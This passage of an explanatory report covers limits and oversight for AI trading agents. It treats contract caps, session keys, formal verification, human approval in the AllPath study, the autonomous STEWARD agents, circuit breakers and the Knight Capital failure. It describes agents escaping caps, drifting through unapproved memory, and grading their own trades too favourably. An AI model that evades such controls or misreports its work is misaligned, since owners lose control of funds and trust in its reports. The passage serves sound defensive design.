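An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, and anyone who holds that key can do anything with the account. The Ethereum proposal *ERC-4337* describes an alternative in which the account is a smart contract with its own rules for accepting instructions.

The agent signs a request instead of an ordinary transaction. An outside party called a bundler collects these requests and submits them to a shared contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls a validation function in the agent's account, which can apply any test its developer has written. If the function rejects the request, the EntryPoint does not execute it. The function can also set a start and end time for the request, so an old trade cannot go through hours later.

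Requests normally carry sequence numbers, so a stuck request can delay the ones after it. ERC-4337 lets an account keep a separate sequence for administrative requests. An owner can then revoke a key without waiting for the agent's pending trades.

*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) is a standard that gives ordinary accounts similar features by letting them adopt a contract's code. The owner can then create secondary keys with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to 1 per cent of the balance per day. The original key can still send any transaction, so an agent that holds it can bypass these limits.

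The adopted code also has unrestricted access to the account, and a badly written contract can give an attacker almost complete control. Adopting the code does not run any setup steps, so unless the contract requires the owner's signature on its initial settings, a stranger can submit different settings before the owner does.

*EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes a way to switch off the original key. The draft would not cover contracts that check signatures themselves, as some token contracts do when an owner signs a permission to spend tokens. A thief with the original key could still use it to take those tokens.

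### Session keys and revocation

A session key is a secondary key with limited permissions, usually for a limited time. Biconomy's software lets developers restrict a key to particular contracts, functions, parameter values, amounts, networks and dates. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an application that may spend up to 10 USDC a day on ether for a month. Even if the application is faulty, it can spend at most about 300 USDC.

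MetaMask's feature follows *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for requesting permissions from a wallet. The standard covers how an application asks for a permission and how the owner revokes it, but leaves enforcement to the wallet. *ERC-7715* states that users must ultimately trust their wallet software, so a developer should test what the wallet actually blocks.

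Polygon's *Smart Sessions deep dive* describes a system that enforces payment limits twice. The session key stays inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read. Software in Polygon's service checks each payment against the permissions before the enclave signs it, and a contract checks the payment again on the blockchain. By default, the limit on token payments applies to their total. A developer can apply it to each payment separately instead, but then a limit of 100 dollars allows a hundred payments of 100 dollars.

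When an owner revokes a session, Polygon's service stops using the key immediately, but the contract continues to accept it until the wallet's next transaction updates the list of permitted keys. This gap matters only if someone has extracted the key from the enclave, which is also when an owner most needs revocation. The contract enforces the expiry date even without that update, so short sessions limit the damage.

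Revoking a key does not undo what the agent has already done with it. Before a contract can take tokens from an account, the account must approve an amount, and many applications request an unlimited approval. This approval stays in force after the session ends, so the owner must cancel it separately.

A delay on increases to the limits is useful. Without one, a thief with the owner's key could raise the limits and then steal within them. If an increase takes effect only after two days, the owner has time to notice and cancel it. Reductions should take effect immediately. Spectra's *Whitelisted actions* describes vaults that have a delay module and let managers perform only approved actions. The vaults also forbid delegate calls, which run another contract's code with the vault's powers.

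TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes early-stage wallets that divide control between an owner and an agent, much as DX Terminal Pro did. It warns that nobody has audited the contracts and recommends them only for experiments with test money.

### Why a cap per trade is not enough

Suppose a vault caps each trade at 5 per cent of its value, allows 1 per cent slippage, and trades in a pool with a 0.3 per cent fee. The most that one trade can lose to slippage and fees is

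5% × (1% + 0.3%) = 0.065%

of the vault. An agent that trades 12 times an hour makes 288 trades a day. If it keeps buying and selling the same token at the worst permitted price, it loses

1 − (1 − 0.00065)²⁸⁸ ≈ 17%

of the vault in a day. Each trade is small, but together they move more than 14 times the vault's value.

A cap on the total traded per day solves this. If the agent can trade at most 20 per cent of the vault's value per day, it can lose at most 0.26 per cent of that value per day (20% × 1.3%). The table compares the two designs with the tightest settings in DX Terminal Pro (a 5 per cent trade cap and 0.10 per cent slippage) at that event's 2.3 per cent fee. It assumes 12 trades an hour and treats each cap as a share of the whole vault.

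| Limits | Maximum loss per trade, per cent | Per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per trade | 0.065 | 17 | 73 |
| 5% per trade and 20% per day | 0.065 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| Tightest DX Terminal Pro settings | 0.12 | 29 | 91 |

The waiting times in DX Terminal Pro's prompt would have slowed an agent that followed them, but they do not guarantee a delay because the model could fail to follow them.

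The daily cap also gives the owner time to respond. An owner who takes three days to notice a faulty agent could lose 43 per cent of the vault with only the per-trade cap, but less than 1 per cent with both caps.

Losses can also add up within a single trade. CodeHawks' *CurveAdapter has cumulative slippage issue* (2025) describes a contract that applied its slippage tolerance to each step of a route. With a 1 per cent tolerance, a two-step trade from one dollar token to another through ether could lose 1.99 per cent. If each step also costs a 0.3 per cent fee, the maximum daily loss in the example above rises from 17 to 31 per cent. The contract should instead check the final amount received.

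Enzyme, which provides contracts for investment vaults, limits the loss directly. A vault sets a tolerance, such as 10 per cent over seven days. The contract adds up the slippage from each trade, and the running total falls at a steady rate that would take it from 10 per cent to zero in seven days. In the worst week, a manager can therefore lose nearly twice the stated tolerance, with 10 per cent lost at once and almost another 10 per cent as the total falls.

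Enzyme's *Risks & Nuances* says this limit catches some losses that a slippage setting on each trade misses. But it does not apply to some adapters, which are contracts that connect a vault to outside services. Enzyme's *Asset Management* says the limit is also meant to stop deliberate attempts to drain a vault. Elsewhere, Enzyme calls such policies "operational guardrails, not a guarantee against a malicious Asset Manager".

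One reason for this caution is that a manager can trap money without recording a loss. Enzyme's *Known Risks & Mitigations* explains that a manager can move assets into positions outside the vault, and that depositors cannot force the manager to return them. Those assets may still count towards the vault's value, in which case the move does not trigger the loss limit. Owners who do not trust the manager can forbid outside positions.

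### The reference price

The loss bound depends on an accurate reference price. The contract can check that a trade delivers the minimum quantity, but not whether that minimum was reasonable.

In the pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollars, an attacker who buys 10 ether raises the quoted price from 2,000 to 2,469 dollars. If the agent takes its reference price from the pool, a 1 per cent tolerance allows it to pay up to 2,494 dollars for one ether that costs 2,000 elsewhere. Including the 0.3 per cent fee, the agent loses about 20 per cent of the amount it trades. If it trades 5 per cent of the vault, the loss is about 1 per cent of the vault's value, roughly 15 times the calculated maximum. The attacker can then sell the 10 ether back at the higher price.

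A vault can take its reference price from an independent oracle instead. The guarantee then holds only if the oracle's price is right, and Aave's mistaken price cap showed that a trusted price can be wrong. A new memecoin may trade in only one pool, leaving no independent price to use.

Even a correct reference price does not protect the vault if a token loses its value after the purchase. With a cap of 5 per cent per trade, an agent can put half the vault into one token in ten trades, at a maximum cost of 0.65 per cent in slippage and fees. If the token becomes worthless, the vault loses half its value even though the agent kept within both limits. A daily cap of 20 per cent would only spread the purchases over three days. In DX Terminal Pro, the median vault lost more than half its stake even though no operator could withdraw anything.

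A limit on holdings addresses part of this risk. If the contract caps each memecoin at 10 per cent of the vault, the failure of one coin costs the vault about 10 per cent at most. But an agent can still hold ten memecoins that all fall together, so the vault also needs a limit on memecoins as a group.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification means mathematically proving properties of a contract's code. Suppose a contract enforces a daily cap, C, by storing the amount traded so far, s, and rejecting a new trade of size a unless s + a ≤ C. To prove that s never exceeds C, an analyst shows that s starts at zero and that no function in the contract can raise it above C.

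Verification software can check whether a property holds for every possible input at once because it examines each function with symbols instead of particular numbers. It either proves the property, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

A proof may still establish the wrong property. Suppose s returns to zero at midnight. The agent can then trade twice the cap in two minutes, by trading the full amount at 23:59 and again at 00:01. *Policy Vault*, the documentation for a small vault project, describes a daily limit that resets at midnight UTC, but also says the limit prevents excess spending in any 24-hour period. Software that tried to prove the second statement would find the two trades around midnight as a counterexample. If the analyst asked only for a proof of the limit per calendar day, the proof would succeed without revealing the mistake.

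A correct check can also be useless if it receives the wrong value. The security firm Zellic reviewed *Rainmaker*, a project whose staking contract passed a minimum amount with every deposit and withdrawal. Zellic's *Missing slippage limits allow front-running* reports that this minimum was always zero. A proof that each trade returned at least the minimum would have succeeded, because every trade returns at least zero.

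A proof also relies on the behaviour of other contracts. Many contracts keep a fixed address but pass each call to a separate contract that contains the logic, and an administrator can replace that logic. An address on the vault's permitted list can therefore start running different code without any change to the list. A developer can check which permitted contracts have replaceable logic and monitor them, but must trust their administrators between checks.

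Even if its contract has not changed, a vault can follow all its rules when it deposits money in a permitted lending service and still lose the deposit when an attacker exploits that service. PwC Switzerland's *Avantgarde Finance*, a review of Enzyme's code, excludes the security of connected services such as Uniswap and notes that a loss there could become a loss for the fund. A cap on the amount in each service limits the damage, as long as the services do not depend on one another.

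### Proofs about the model

Formal verification applies to the contract, while other techniques provide evidence about the model. An owner normally has to trust the operator about which model chose a trade. The operator could advertise an expensive model and run a cheap one, or change the prompt without telling anyone.

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which program ran. The processor loads the program into an enclave, computes a fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer installed. If the fingerprint covers the model, the prompt template and the harness, anyone can compare it with the fingerprint of the published version. They must still trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some enclaves.

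A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted processor. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each decision, the operator produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint turned a stated input into a stated output. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

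Neither technique shows that the output was sensible. If the input contains a false price or an attacker's instruction, the proof of the model's answer is still valid. Each of the 1,544 vaults that bought FEET within an hour could have supplied a proof that Qwen had chosen the token, but this would not have reduced the rush.

The proof must also cover the random numbers the model uses. Otherwise, an operator can run the model twenty times on the same input, pick the answer it prefers, and publish a valid proof for only that answer. The operator can rule this out by committing to the random numbers before seeing the input.

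Secure hardware may be more useful for running the program that signs transactions than for running the model. In DX Terminal Pro, someone who stole the operator key might have been able to bypass the server's list of permitted tokens. If the key existed only inside an enclave that always checked the list before signing, a thief would have to break the enclave first. Polygon's design uses this approach for payments and adds the contract's own checks as a second barrier.

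### When a limit blocks the exit

Tight limits also stop good trades. Enzyme warns that reducing the slippage tolerance may cause transactions to fail, and this is most likely when prices move quickly. A daily cap can be more dangerous, because it can stop an agent from exiting a position that is losing value.

Suppose a vault holds 60,000 dollars' worth of a token, and its contract allows 20,000 dollars of trades a day. The token starts to fall by 30 per cent a day. The agent sells 20,000 dollars' worth immediately, another 20,000 the next day, and the rest, now worth 5,600, on the third day. It recovers 45,600 dollars, so the cap has cost 14,400. If the agent had already used the first day's allowance to buy something else, it would recover only 35,400.

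An emergency procedure can run into the same obstacles. Superform, which runs vaults that invest in other services, has an "Emergency Exit" that tries to withdraw money from a failing investment. The investment must be on the vault's approved list, the data must be up to date, and the contract must not be paused. The withdrawal must also pass waiting periods and risk checks. Each condition has a purpose, but a crash that disrupts the data feed could block the exit.

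One reply is that a limit should never block an action that reduces risk. A contract can safely apply this rule to some actions. Repaying a loan, cancelling an order and returning funds to the owner's address do not expose the vault to a bad price, so the contract can exempt them from its volume caps and allow them during a pause, provided that the agent cannot change the owner's address.

Sales are harder to exempt. Selling ether reduces risk for an agent whose only position is ether, but raises it for one that holds ether to offset a short position. An attacker can also exploit an exemption with no price limit by getting the agent to sell all its holdings into a pool with little liquidity.

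A better rule exempts sales from the daily cap but keeps a looser price limit. Suppose the contract limits purchases to 20 per cent of the vault per day, with 1 per cent slippage, and lets the agent sell any amount with 5 per cent slippage. Each trade also costs 0.3 per cent. On the first day, the agent can sell at most everything it already holds plus everything it buys that day, so its maximum loss to slippage and fees is about

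20% × 1.3% + 120% × 5.3% ≈ 6.6%.

After that, the agent can sell only what it has newly bought, and the maximum loss falls to about 20% × (1.3% + 5.3%) = 1.3 per cent a day. The owner accepts a larger possible loss from a faulty agent so that the agent can exit a falling market.

In a severe crash, even a 5 per cent tolerance may make every sale fail. The contract could let the owner, but not the agent, sell below that limit. DX Terminal Pro gave owners an emergency sale of this kind, though an owner asleep during the crash cannot use it.

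## AllPath: code checks, human approval and monitoring

A contract can enforce an owner's limits, but it can't check whether a trading rule is sensible or whether a stop-loss program is still running. People and monitoring software have to do that, and their job is harder when the agent rewrites its own rules. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that does so every night. It traded US shares and options at live prices in a paper account, with no money at risk and no blockchain. An agent in DeFi would still need similar checks on its rule changes, and its owner would face the same delays in approving them and the same danger of approving a change that is described incorrectly on the screen.

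### Code, agent and operator

Each AllPath strategy is a text file with a thesis (the reason for the position), buying and selling rules, an authorisation level and a status. During market hours, ordinary code compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule applies, the code notifies the operator, queues an order for approval or trades automatically, depending on the strategy's authorisation level. After the market closes, Claude Opus 5 reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies. The operator can also discuss changes with a separate chat agent.

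Zhang and Li divide the checking among code, the agent and a person. Code decides questions with a definite answer, such as whether an order exceeds a cap.

The agent checks its own work in the nightly review. It can read market data and its own records but can't place orders or approve anything, and by default it gets at most 12 rounds of tool use. The agent found a serious error in a strategy for Nvidia shares, which allowed further purchases while the position's weight was below 12, intended to mean 12 per cent of the account. The software measured weights as decimals, so even a position that filled the whole account had a weight of 1, and the condition never blocked a purchase. The code had accepted the condition because it was well formed. A developer could catch such errors by checking whether any weight between 0 and 1 would make the condition false.

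The person judges whether a well-formed rule is a good idea.

### What the agent may not change

Before a revision takes effect, code checks that the strategy file still matches, byte for byte, the version the agent started from. The revision must have a higher version number and may change only the strategy's thesis and rules, not its authorisation or status. So the agent can tighten a stop-loss, but it can't give itself permission to trade without approval or switch off a strategy's monitoring.

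The first check prevents one approval from undoing another. Suppose two revisions start from a file with a stop at 140 dollars, and the operator approves the one that raises it to 150. The other revision changes a different rule but still contains the old stop, so applying it would move the stop back to 140. A reviewer found this fault before release.

The freeze limits the agent's authority more than its risk-taking. One proposal would have raised the caps on a position's weight, and it passed every check because the caps were part of the rules that proposals could change. In DeFi, the owner could keep such a cap in the vault contract, where the agent's key cannot change it.

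The agent's behaviour can also change through memory, despite the freeze. Zhang and Li say the nightly review can influence future behaviour only through revision proposals, but the review can also write lessons to memory without anyone's approval. By the end of the study, the paper account held 141 such lessons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "memory misevolution" for the drift that can follow when an agent stores apparently successful decisions and reuses them as guidance. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found unintended changes of this general kind even in agents built on leading models.

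For example, the AllPath agent recorded in one lesson that approval delays often led to trades on the wrong side of a rule's trigger price, and that it should not treat differences of about 1 per cent as a fault. This lesson is a reasonable response to the delays, but it could lead later reviews to overlook a real fault of that size.

### With and without approval

From 11 to 27 August 2026, every revision from the nightly review needed the operator's approval. After that, these revisions took effect automatically if they passed the code checks, while changes proposed through the chat agent still needed approval.

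| | Nightly review, with approval | Nightly review, automatic | Chat, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October | 28 August–2 October |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | – | 1 |
| Replaced by a newer draft | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both rejected revisions from the first period would have bought chip shares near the market price, after a rally had lifted it above the strategy's planned purchase prices. The operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. The vetoes show that a person can contribute a view the agent lacks. Zhang and Li don't report which view proved right, so it is unclear whether the vetoes prevented a loss.

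The code checks rejected none of the 56 automatic revisions, but this is little evidence of the revisions' quality because the checks test only their form. The revisions added 19 rules. The operator later used the chat agent to remove 11 of them, a median of eight days after they were added, and a later nightly review removed two more.

Four of the 11 removals were of the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September. This one decision strongly influenced the median. The operator may also have removed some rules for reasons other than poor quality. But a rule added at the end of September had only a few days to be removed before the count ended.

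The first period's rejection rate is too uncertain to show how many of the second period's 56 automatic revisions would have been rejected. Two rejections out of six would scale to about 19 of the 56, but they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent, or 2 to 44 rejections. The market also changed between the periods, and 24 of the automatic revisions came from a second account, which recorded the operator's real holdings, placed no orders and joined the nightly reviews only in mid-September. Zhang and Li therefore don't claim that either policy was safer. A better test would assign strategies to the two policies at random and run both at once.

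The operator was also the paper's first author, and recorded the reasons for the two vetoes only on 12 September, about two to three weeks after making them. Outsiders can read a public journal of the trades, but the counts of revisions come from an internal ledger. Zhang and Li suggest that their findings about human approval are a lower bound because no money was at stake, but they also say financial stress could make a person either more vigilant or more anxious and inclined to interfere, so the findings could be biased in either direction.

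### What approval costs

In the first period, the operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a revision. The quickest decision took 11 minutes and the slowest took 80.7 hours, over a weekend. US exchanges were closed for much of that time, but DeFi markets trade around the clock. At a daily volatility of 5 per cent, a price typically moves about 3 per cent in 8.8 hours and 9 per cent in 80.7 hours.

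Waiting for approval also delayed orders, by about 20 to 120 minutes according to the agent's notes. In one example from the notes, a price above $1,050 triggered a sale of Micron shares, but the sale went through at $1,038. AllPath therefore shows the operator how far the price has moved since the trigger. In its demonstration data, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 triggers at $154.62, but the price has reached $164.15 by the time the operator sees the request. The owner of a DeFi agent could guard against late approvals by setting an expiry time and a price limit on each order.

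Human approval works better for rule changes than for urgent exits. Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging in October 2025 took 12 minutes, which would have left an owner little time to read an approval request.

People may also stop reading requests if they receive too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent rejected a clearly dangerous command. That share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the figures may overstate the problem for an owner guarding savings. Still, they are a reason to ask for approval only of a few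 important changes and leave routine trades to hard limits.

### Approving what the screen shows

A careful operator can still approve the wrong thing if the screen is misleading. AllPath once displayed the time it had submitted an order, Monday at 16:27, as the time of the trade, which took place on Tuesday at 09:34. The operator worked from the wrong time for 17 hours. AllPath now labels the two times separately. Each time the operator opens a proposed change, AllPath also recalculates it against the current strategy file.

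Attackers can exploit the same weakness, and requiring more signatures does not help if every signer relies on the same false display. In the 2025 theft of about 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit, at least three people had to approve the transfer. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* describes how attackers altered the wallet's web interface so that the signers saw a routine internal transfer. The attackers had reached the interface through a wallet developer's computer, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

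Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking transactions with separate software on a second computer. Newer wallets can also translate a transaction's raw data into a readable sentence. *Transactions*, a guide on ethereum.org, gives the example of a swap of 1,000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH, a token that represents ether. The signer must still trust the translation, so a second check is worthwhile for large sums.

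### Faults that passed every check

Zhang and Li list 20 faults and design changes. Reviewers found 13 faults before release by attacking the software, and six appeared only in operation. The most serious of these involved no forbidden action.

All four of AllPath's live strategies once had the status "draft" for several days. The code monitored only active strategies, so the stop-losses on these four could not trigger, but every page displayed the strategies as normal. The software's example file shows how easy this was to miss, because its status is "draft" while its stop-loss is marked "armed". The agent could not have activated the strategies itself, because it cannot change a strategy's status in either direction. The operator found the problem by hand, and AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored".

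In another case, the broker's system returned a success code but no order numbers for option orders placed while the market was closed. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although they did not exist. Each had come from a rule that could trigger only once, so five rules became inactive without producing any trades. The operator noticed this when reading the journal. AllPath now treats a response without an order number as an error.

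In the third fault, AllPath sold the shares but could not close the related option for two and a half hours because a software component was missing. The code kept retrying until it succeeded. In DeFi, a similar failure could leave one side of a hedge open in a market that trades around the clock.

### Intended, submitted and settled trades

A monitor can find such faults by comparing the trades and protections the strategy requires, the orders the harness submitted, and the trades that the exchange or blockchain settled.

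| Comparison | What a mismatch reveals | Example in AllPath |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and submitted | Missing trades or protection | Stop-losses in draft strategies |
| Submitted and settled | Failed or non-existent orders | Five option orders without numbers |
| Intended and settled | Positions that should have closed | Option left open after the share sale |

A log built from the agent's own reports can't support these comparisons. AllPath recorded the non-existent orders as submitted, so any review based on that log would start from the same error. The monitor needs the exchange's own list of orders and holdings. European rules require trading firms to make this comparison. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that it helps firms find discrepancies early and calculate their true exposure. The UK text of the rule, in *Resilience of Trading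 Systems*, requires the comparison in real time if outside parties supply their data in real time.

Even that would not have revealed the draft strategies, because AllPath's log and the broker's records would both have shown that no stop had triggered. The monitor also needs to check that each open position has an active rule or order protecting it. A separate alarm should sound if the price-checking program stops running.

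### What a public blockchain makes easier

A public blockchain provides an independent record of settled trades. Anyone can check a vault's holdings, permissions and past transactions without help from the agent's developer or a broker. A monitor should still read this record through a different data provider from the one the agent uses, or one faulty feed could give both the same wrong data.

A transaction identifier in the record doesn't prove that a trade took place, because a transaction receives its identifier before the network includes it in a block. The network can drop the transaction before inclusion, or the transaction can revert. Cyfrin's *The Lifecycle of a Transaction* puts the typical time until an Ethereum transaction becomes final at about 12.8 minutes.

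When an agent trades through a smart-contract account, the outer transaction that carries its request can succeed while the trade inside it fails. Startale's developer guide points to a separate success flag for the inner request. A monitor that reads only the outer result would repeat AllPath's mistake with the broker's success code. The monitor should read the inner flag and then check that the token balances changed as expected.

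A contract can also prevent the fault that used up AllPath's five rules, by executing the trade and marking the rule as used in the same transaction.

The blockchain shows less about what an agent was meant to do. It has no record of a sale that an agent should have made but didn't, or of a stop-loss program that has crashed on a developer's server. DX Terminal Pro stored owners' strategies and settings on the blockchain, so a monitor could at least compare the trades with the instructions.

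### STEWARD: 102 days without human trading decisions

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes STEWARD, a system that ran without a person approving its trades. From 8 April to 10 September 2026, its nine language-model agents traded US shares in a simulated account of 100,000 dollars. Four of them analysed news, company filings, economic data and prices, and a Portfolio Manager set the size of each position. Code turned these decisions into orders and applied hard limits. A Risk Manager, also a language model, could then reduce or reject the orders.

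Once a quarter, another model could propose short additions to the agents' prompts. The proposal format allows changes to the prompts of only six agents, and code enforces this limit, as it enforces limits in AllPath. The Risk Manager and the agent that reviews open positions are not among the six, so no valid proposal can alter their instructions.

But the 102 days don't show how well self-revision works. The code rejected the only proposal in that period because it had 282 characters and the limit was 200. The next one took effect on 30 September, after the trading record ended. The agents did learn from a memory of graded trades, which code updated every day, but none of STEWARD's own prompt changes affected the trading results. People could still change the code and prompts until mid-July.

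Feng and colleagues tested both proposals by running recorded inputs through the prompts with and without each addition. The rejected proposal told the Portfolio Manager to buy less when there was strong bad news, but it barely changed the agent's purchases. The accepted one asked the daily review agent to recommend action on opportunities it had repeatedly missed. The agent responded in the requested form in 5 of 20 replays with the addition and in none without it. It failed to do so in the other 15 partly because its input lacked the count of past misses. Replays can detect a revision that has no effect, which AllPath's checks on form can't do.

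The agents' assessments of their own trades were unreliable. The daily reviewer graded 134 of 163 sales (82 per cent) as correct. When code compared prices over the next 20 days, the shares had done worse than the market after only 42 per cent of the sales that agents had chosen. The two percentages come from different samples, but the gap between them is large.

Feng and colleagues conclude that fixed stops made better exits than the agents did. Shares sold by agents would have gained another 19,900 dollars by the end of the study, compared with 700 for those sold by stops. Over 20 days, however, the agents' exits look better, because the shares they sold beat the market by only 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.1 for those sold by stops.

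STEWARD also shows why a monitor should not treat intended trades as actual ones. Of its 492 orders, 180 expired or were cancelled before they were filled. In simulation, the agents' intended portfolio returned 12.2 per cent, while the actual account returned 5.0 per cent. Unfilled orders explain only part of the gap, since the hard limits also reduced some purchases and stops sold some shares early. A fund that tracks the US market returned 12.4 per cent over the same period.

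### Drawdown breakers

AllPath and STEWARD both have a circuit breaker that responds to losses. AllPath's breaker trips when the account falls by a set fraction from its peak. Trading continues, but the agent's revisions need approval again until a person resets the breaker. STEWARD's breaker trips after a 3 per cent loss in one day, then cancels open purchases and sells everything.

A daily loss limit can miss a slow decline. An account that loses 2 per cent a day never trips a 3 per cent daily breaker, but is down 18 per cent after ten days. A breaker set at 10 per cent below the account's peak would trip on the sixth day.

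AllPath's breaker never tripped, and STEWARD's never had to sell. Feng and colleagues therefore tested STEWARD's hard limits on share prices from 2015 to 2026, without any language model. For a strategy that bought rising shares, the limits reduced the largest drawdown from 61 to 33 per cent, but they also reduced annual growth from 61 to 41 per cent. Without the breaker, the largest drawdown was 60 per cent, so the breaker provided nearly all the protection. These figures are useful only for comparison, because Feng and colleagues chose the shares in 2026, when they already knew which companies had survived.

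The backtest assumes the breaker can sell everything at the day's closing price for a cost of 0.05 per cent. A similar breaker for crypto could lose far more on its sales if the market were as thin as it was in October 2025.

The live period provides less evidence than it may seem to. STEWARD lost only 0.3 per cent between 22 June and 29 July, while a fund of chip shares fell 24.6 per cent, but STEWARD's agents had sold their chip shares in May. In the backtest, the strategy that bought rising shares had a 27 per cent drawdown in that sell-off under the same limits.

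A developer can test a breaker without waiting for a crash by giving it a false account value below the threshold. The test should include a restart while the breaker is tripped, to check that it doesn't reset itself. AllPath's breaker blocks new automatic revisions but leaves earlier ones in force, so the developer should also add a harmful trading rule before the test.

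## Knight Capital, the rules on automated trading, and their reach into decentralised finance

A trading system can also fail because of old code that nobody removed. On 1 August 2012, a server at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, started running code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In about 45 minutes, the firm took on billions of dollars of unwanted positions, which cost it more than 460 million dollars.

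*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case. Knight's software followed fixed rules, but the US and EU regulations for such software also bind regulated firms that use AI agents. These regulations rarely apply to an agent that trades from its user's own wallet.

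### 212 orders, four million trades

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. An old router function called Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight left this function on its servers after 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, and it did not retest the function.

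In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so the flag would start only the new code. Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router, so Power Peg kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

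From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The first attempts at repair made things worse. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an earlier prompt to a misbehaving AI agent could also make things worse, because the old prompt may not fit the current settings, tools and memory, so the developer should stop the agent from trading first.

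### What a test would have found

A test of the new code would have passed, because the new code worked. Knight needed to test the system it had installed. A tester sending flagged orders to servers at random would have had a one-in-eight chance of reaching the faulty server with each order, and would have needed 23 orders for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. Sending one order to each of the eight servers would have been enough. Comparing the code on each server with the intended version would have found the fault without any orders.

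The SEC concludes that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Installing the software in stages gave little protection, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the programme began.

No test in a separate environment would have shown how much the error would cost, because Knight's own trades moved the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Such a test also would not have shown that staff would remove the wrong code.

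A smart contract cannot fail in quite this way, because every computer in the network runs the same code for a given address. But an agent's harness may run on several servers, and one of them can have an outdated prompt or list of permitted tokens. A developer can attach a fingerprint of the prompt, model version and code to every order, and set up an alert for when two versions are trading at once.

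### A limit with no effect

The unwanted shares collected in an account that had a limit of 2 million dollars. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders.

Senior staff could see the positions on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened. But the screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's control on order prices did not apply to orders received before the market opened, such as these 212.

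Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its compliance review was similarly limited, because staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

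Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The payment was less than 3 per cent of what the failure had cost the firm.

### What the law requires of regulated firms

The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar platform. It also covers those that give customers direct access, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule. If a customer connects an agent to an exchange through such a broker, the broker must apply its own limits to the agent's orders.

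The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). It applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade.

| Stage | US market access rule | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | No express duty to test | Tests in a separate environment, approval by a designated person, initial limits |
| Each order | Credit, capital, price and size limits, and a check for duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages |
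| During trading | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency | No express stop function | Immediate cancellation of unexecuted orders |
| Every year | Review, and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment, stress test and validation report |

Although the US rule does not mention testing, the SEC treated Knight's failure to retest old code as part of its breach. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, describes regular tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found this certificate defective because it did not say that the controls themselves complied.

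The US rule also requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial limits, so neither a customer nor the customer's agent can loosen them. A vault contract gives similar protection if the agent's key cannot change the limits, although the vault's owner usually can.

### Why the EU rule does not rely on tests

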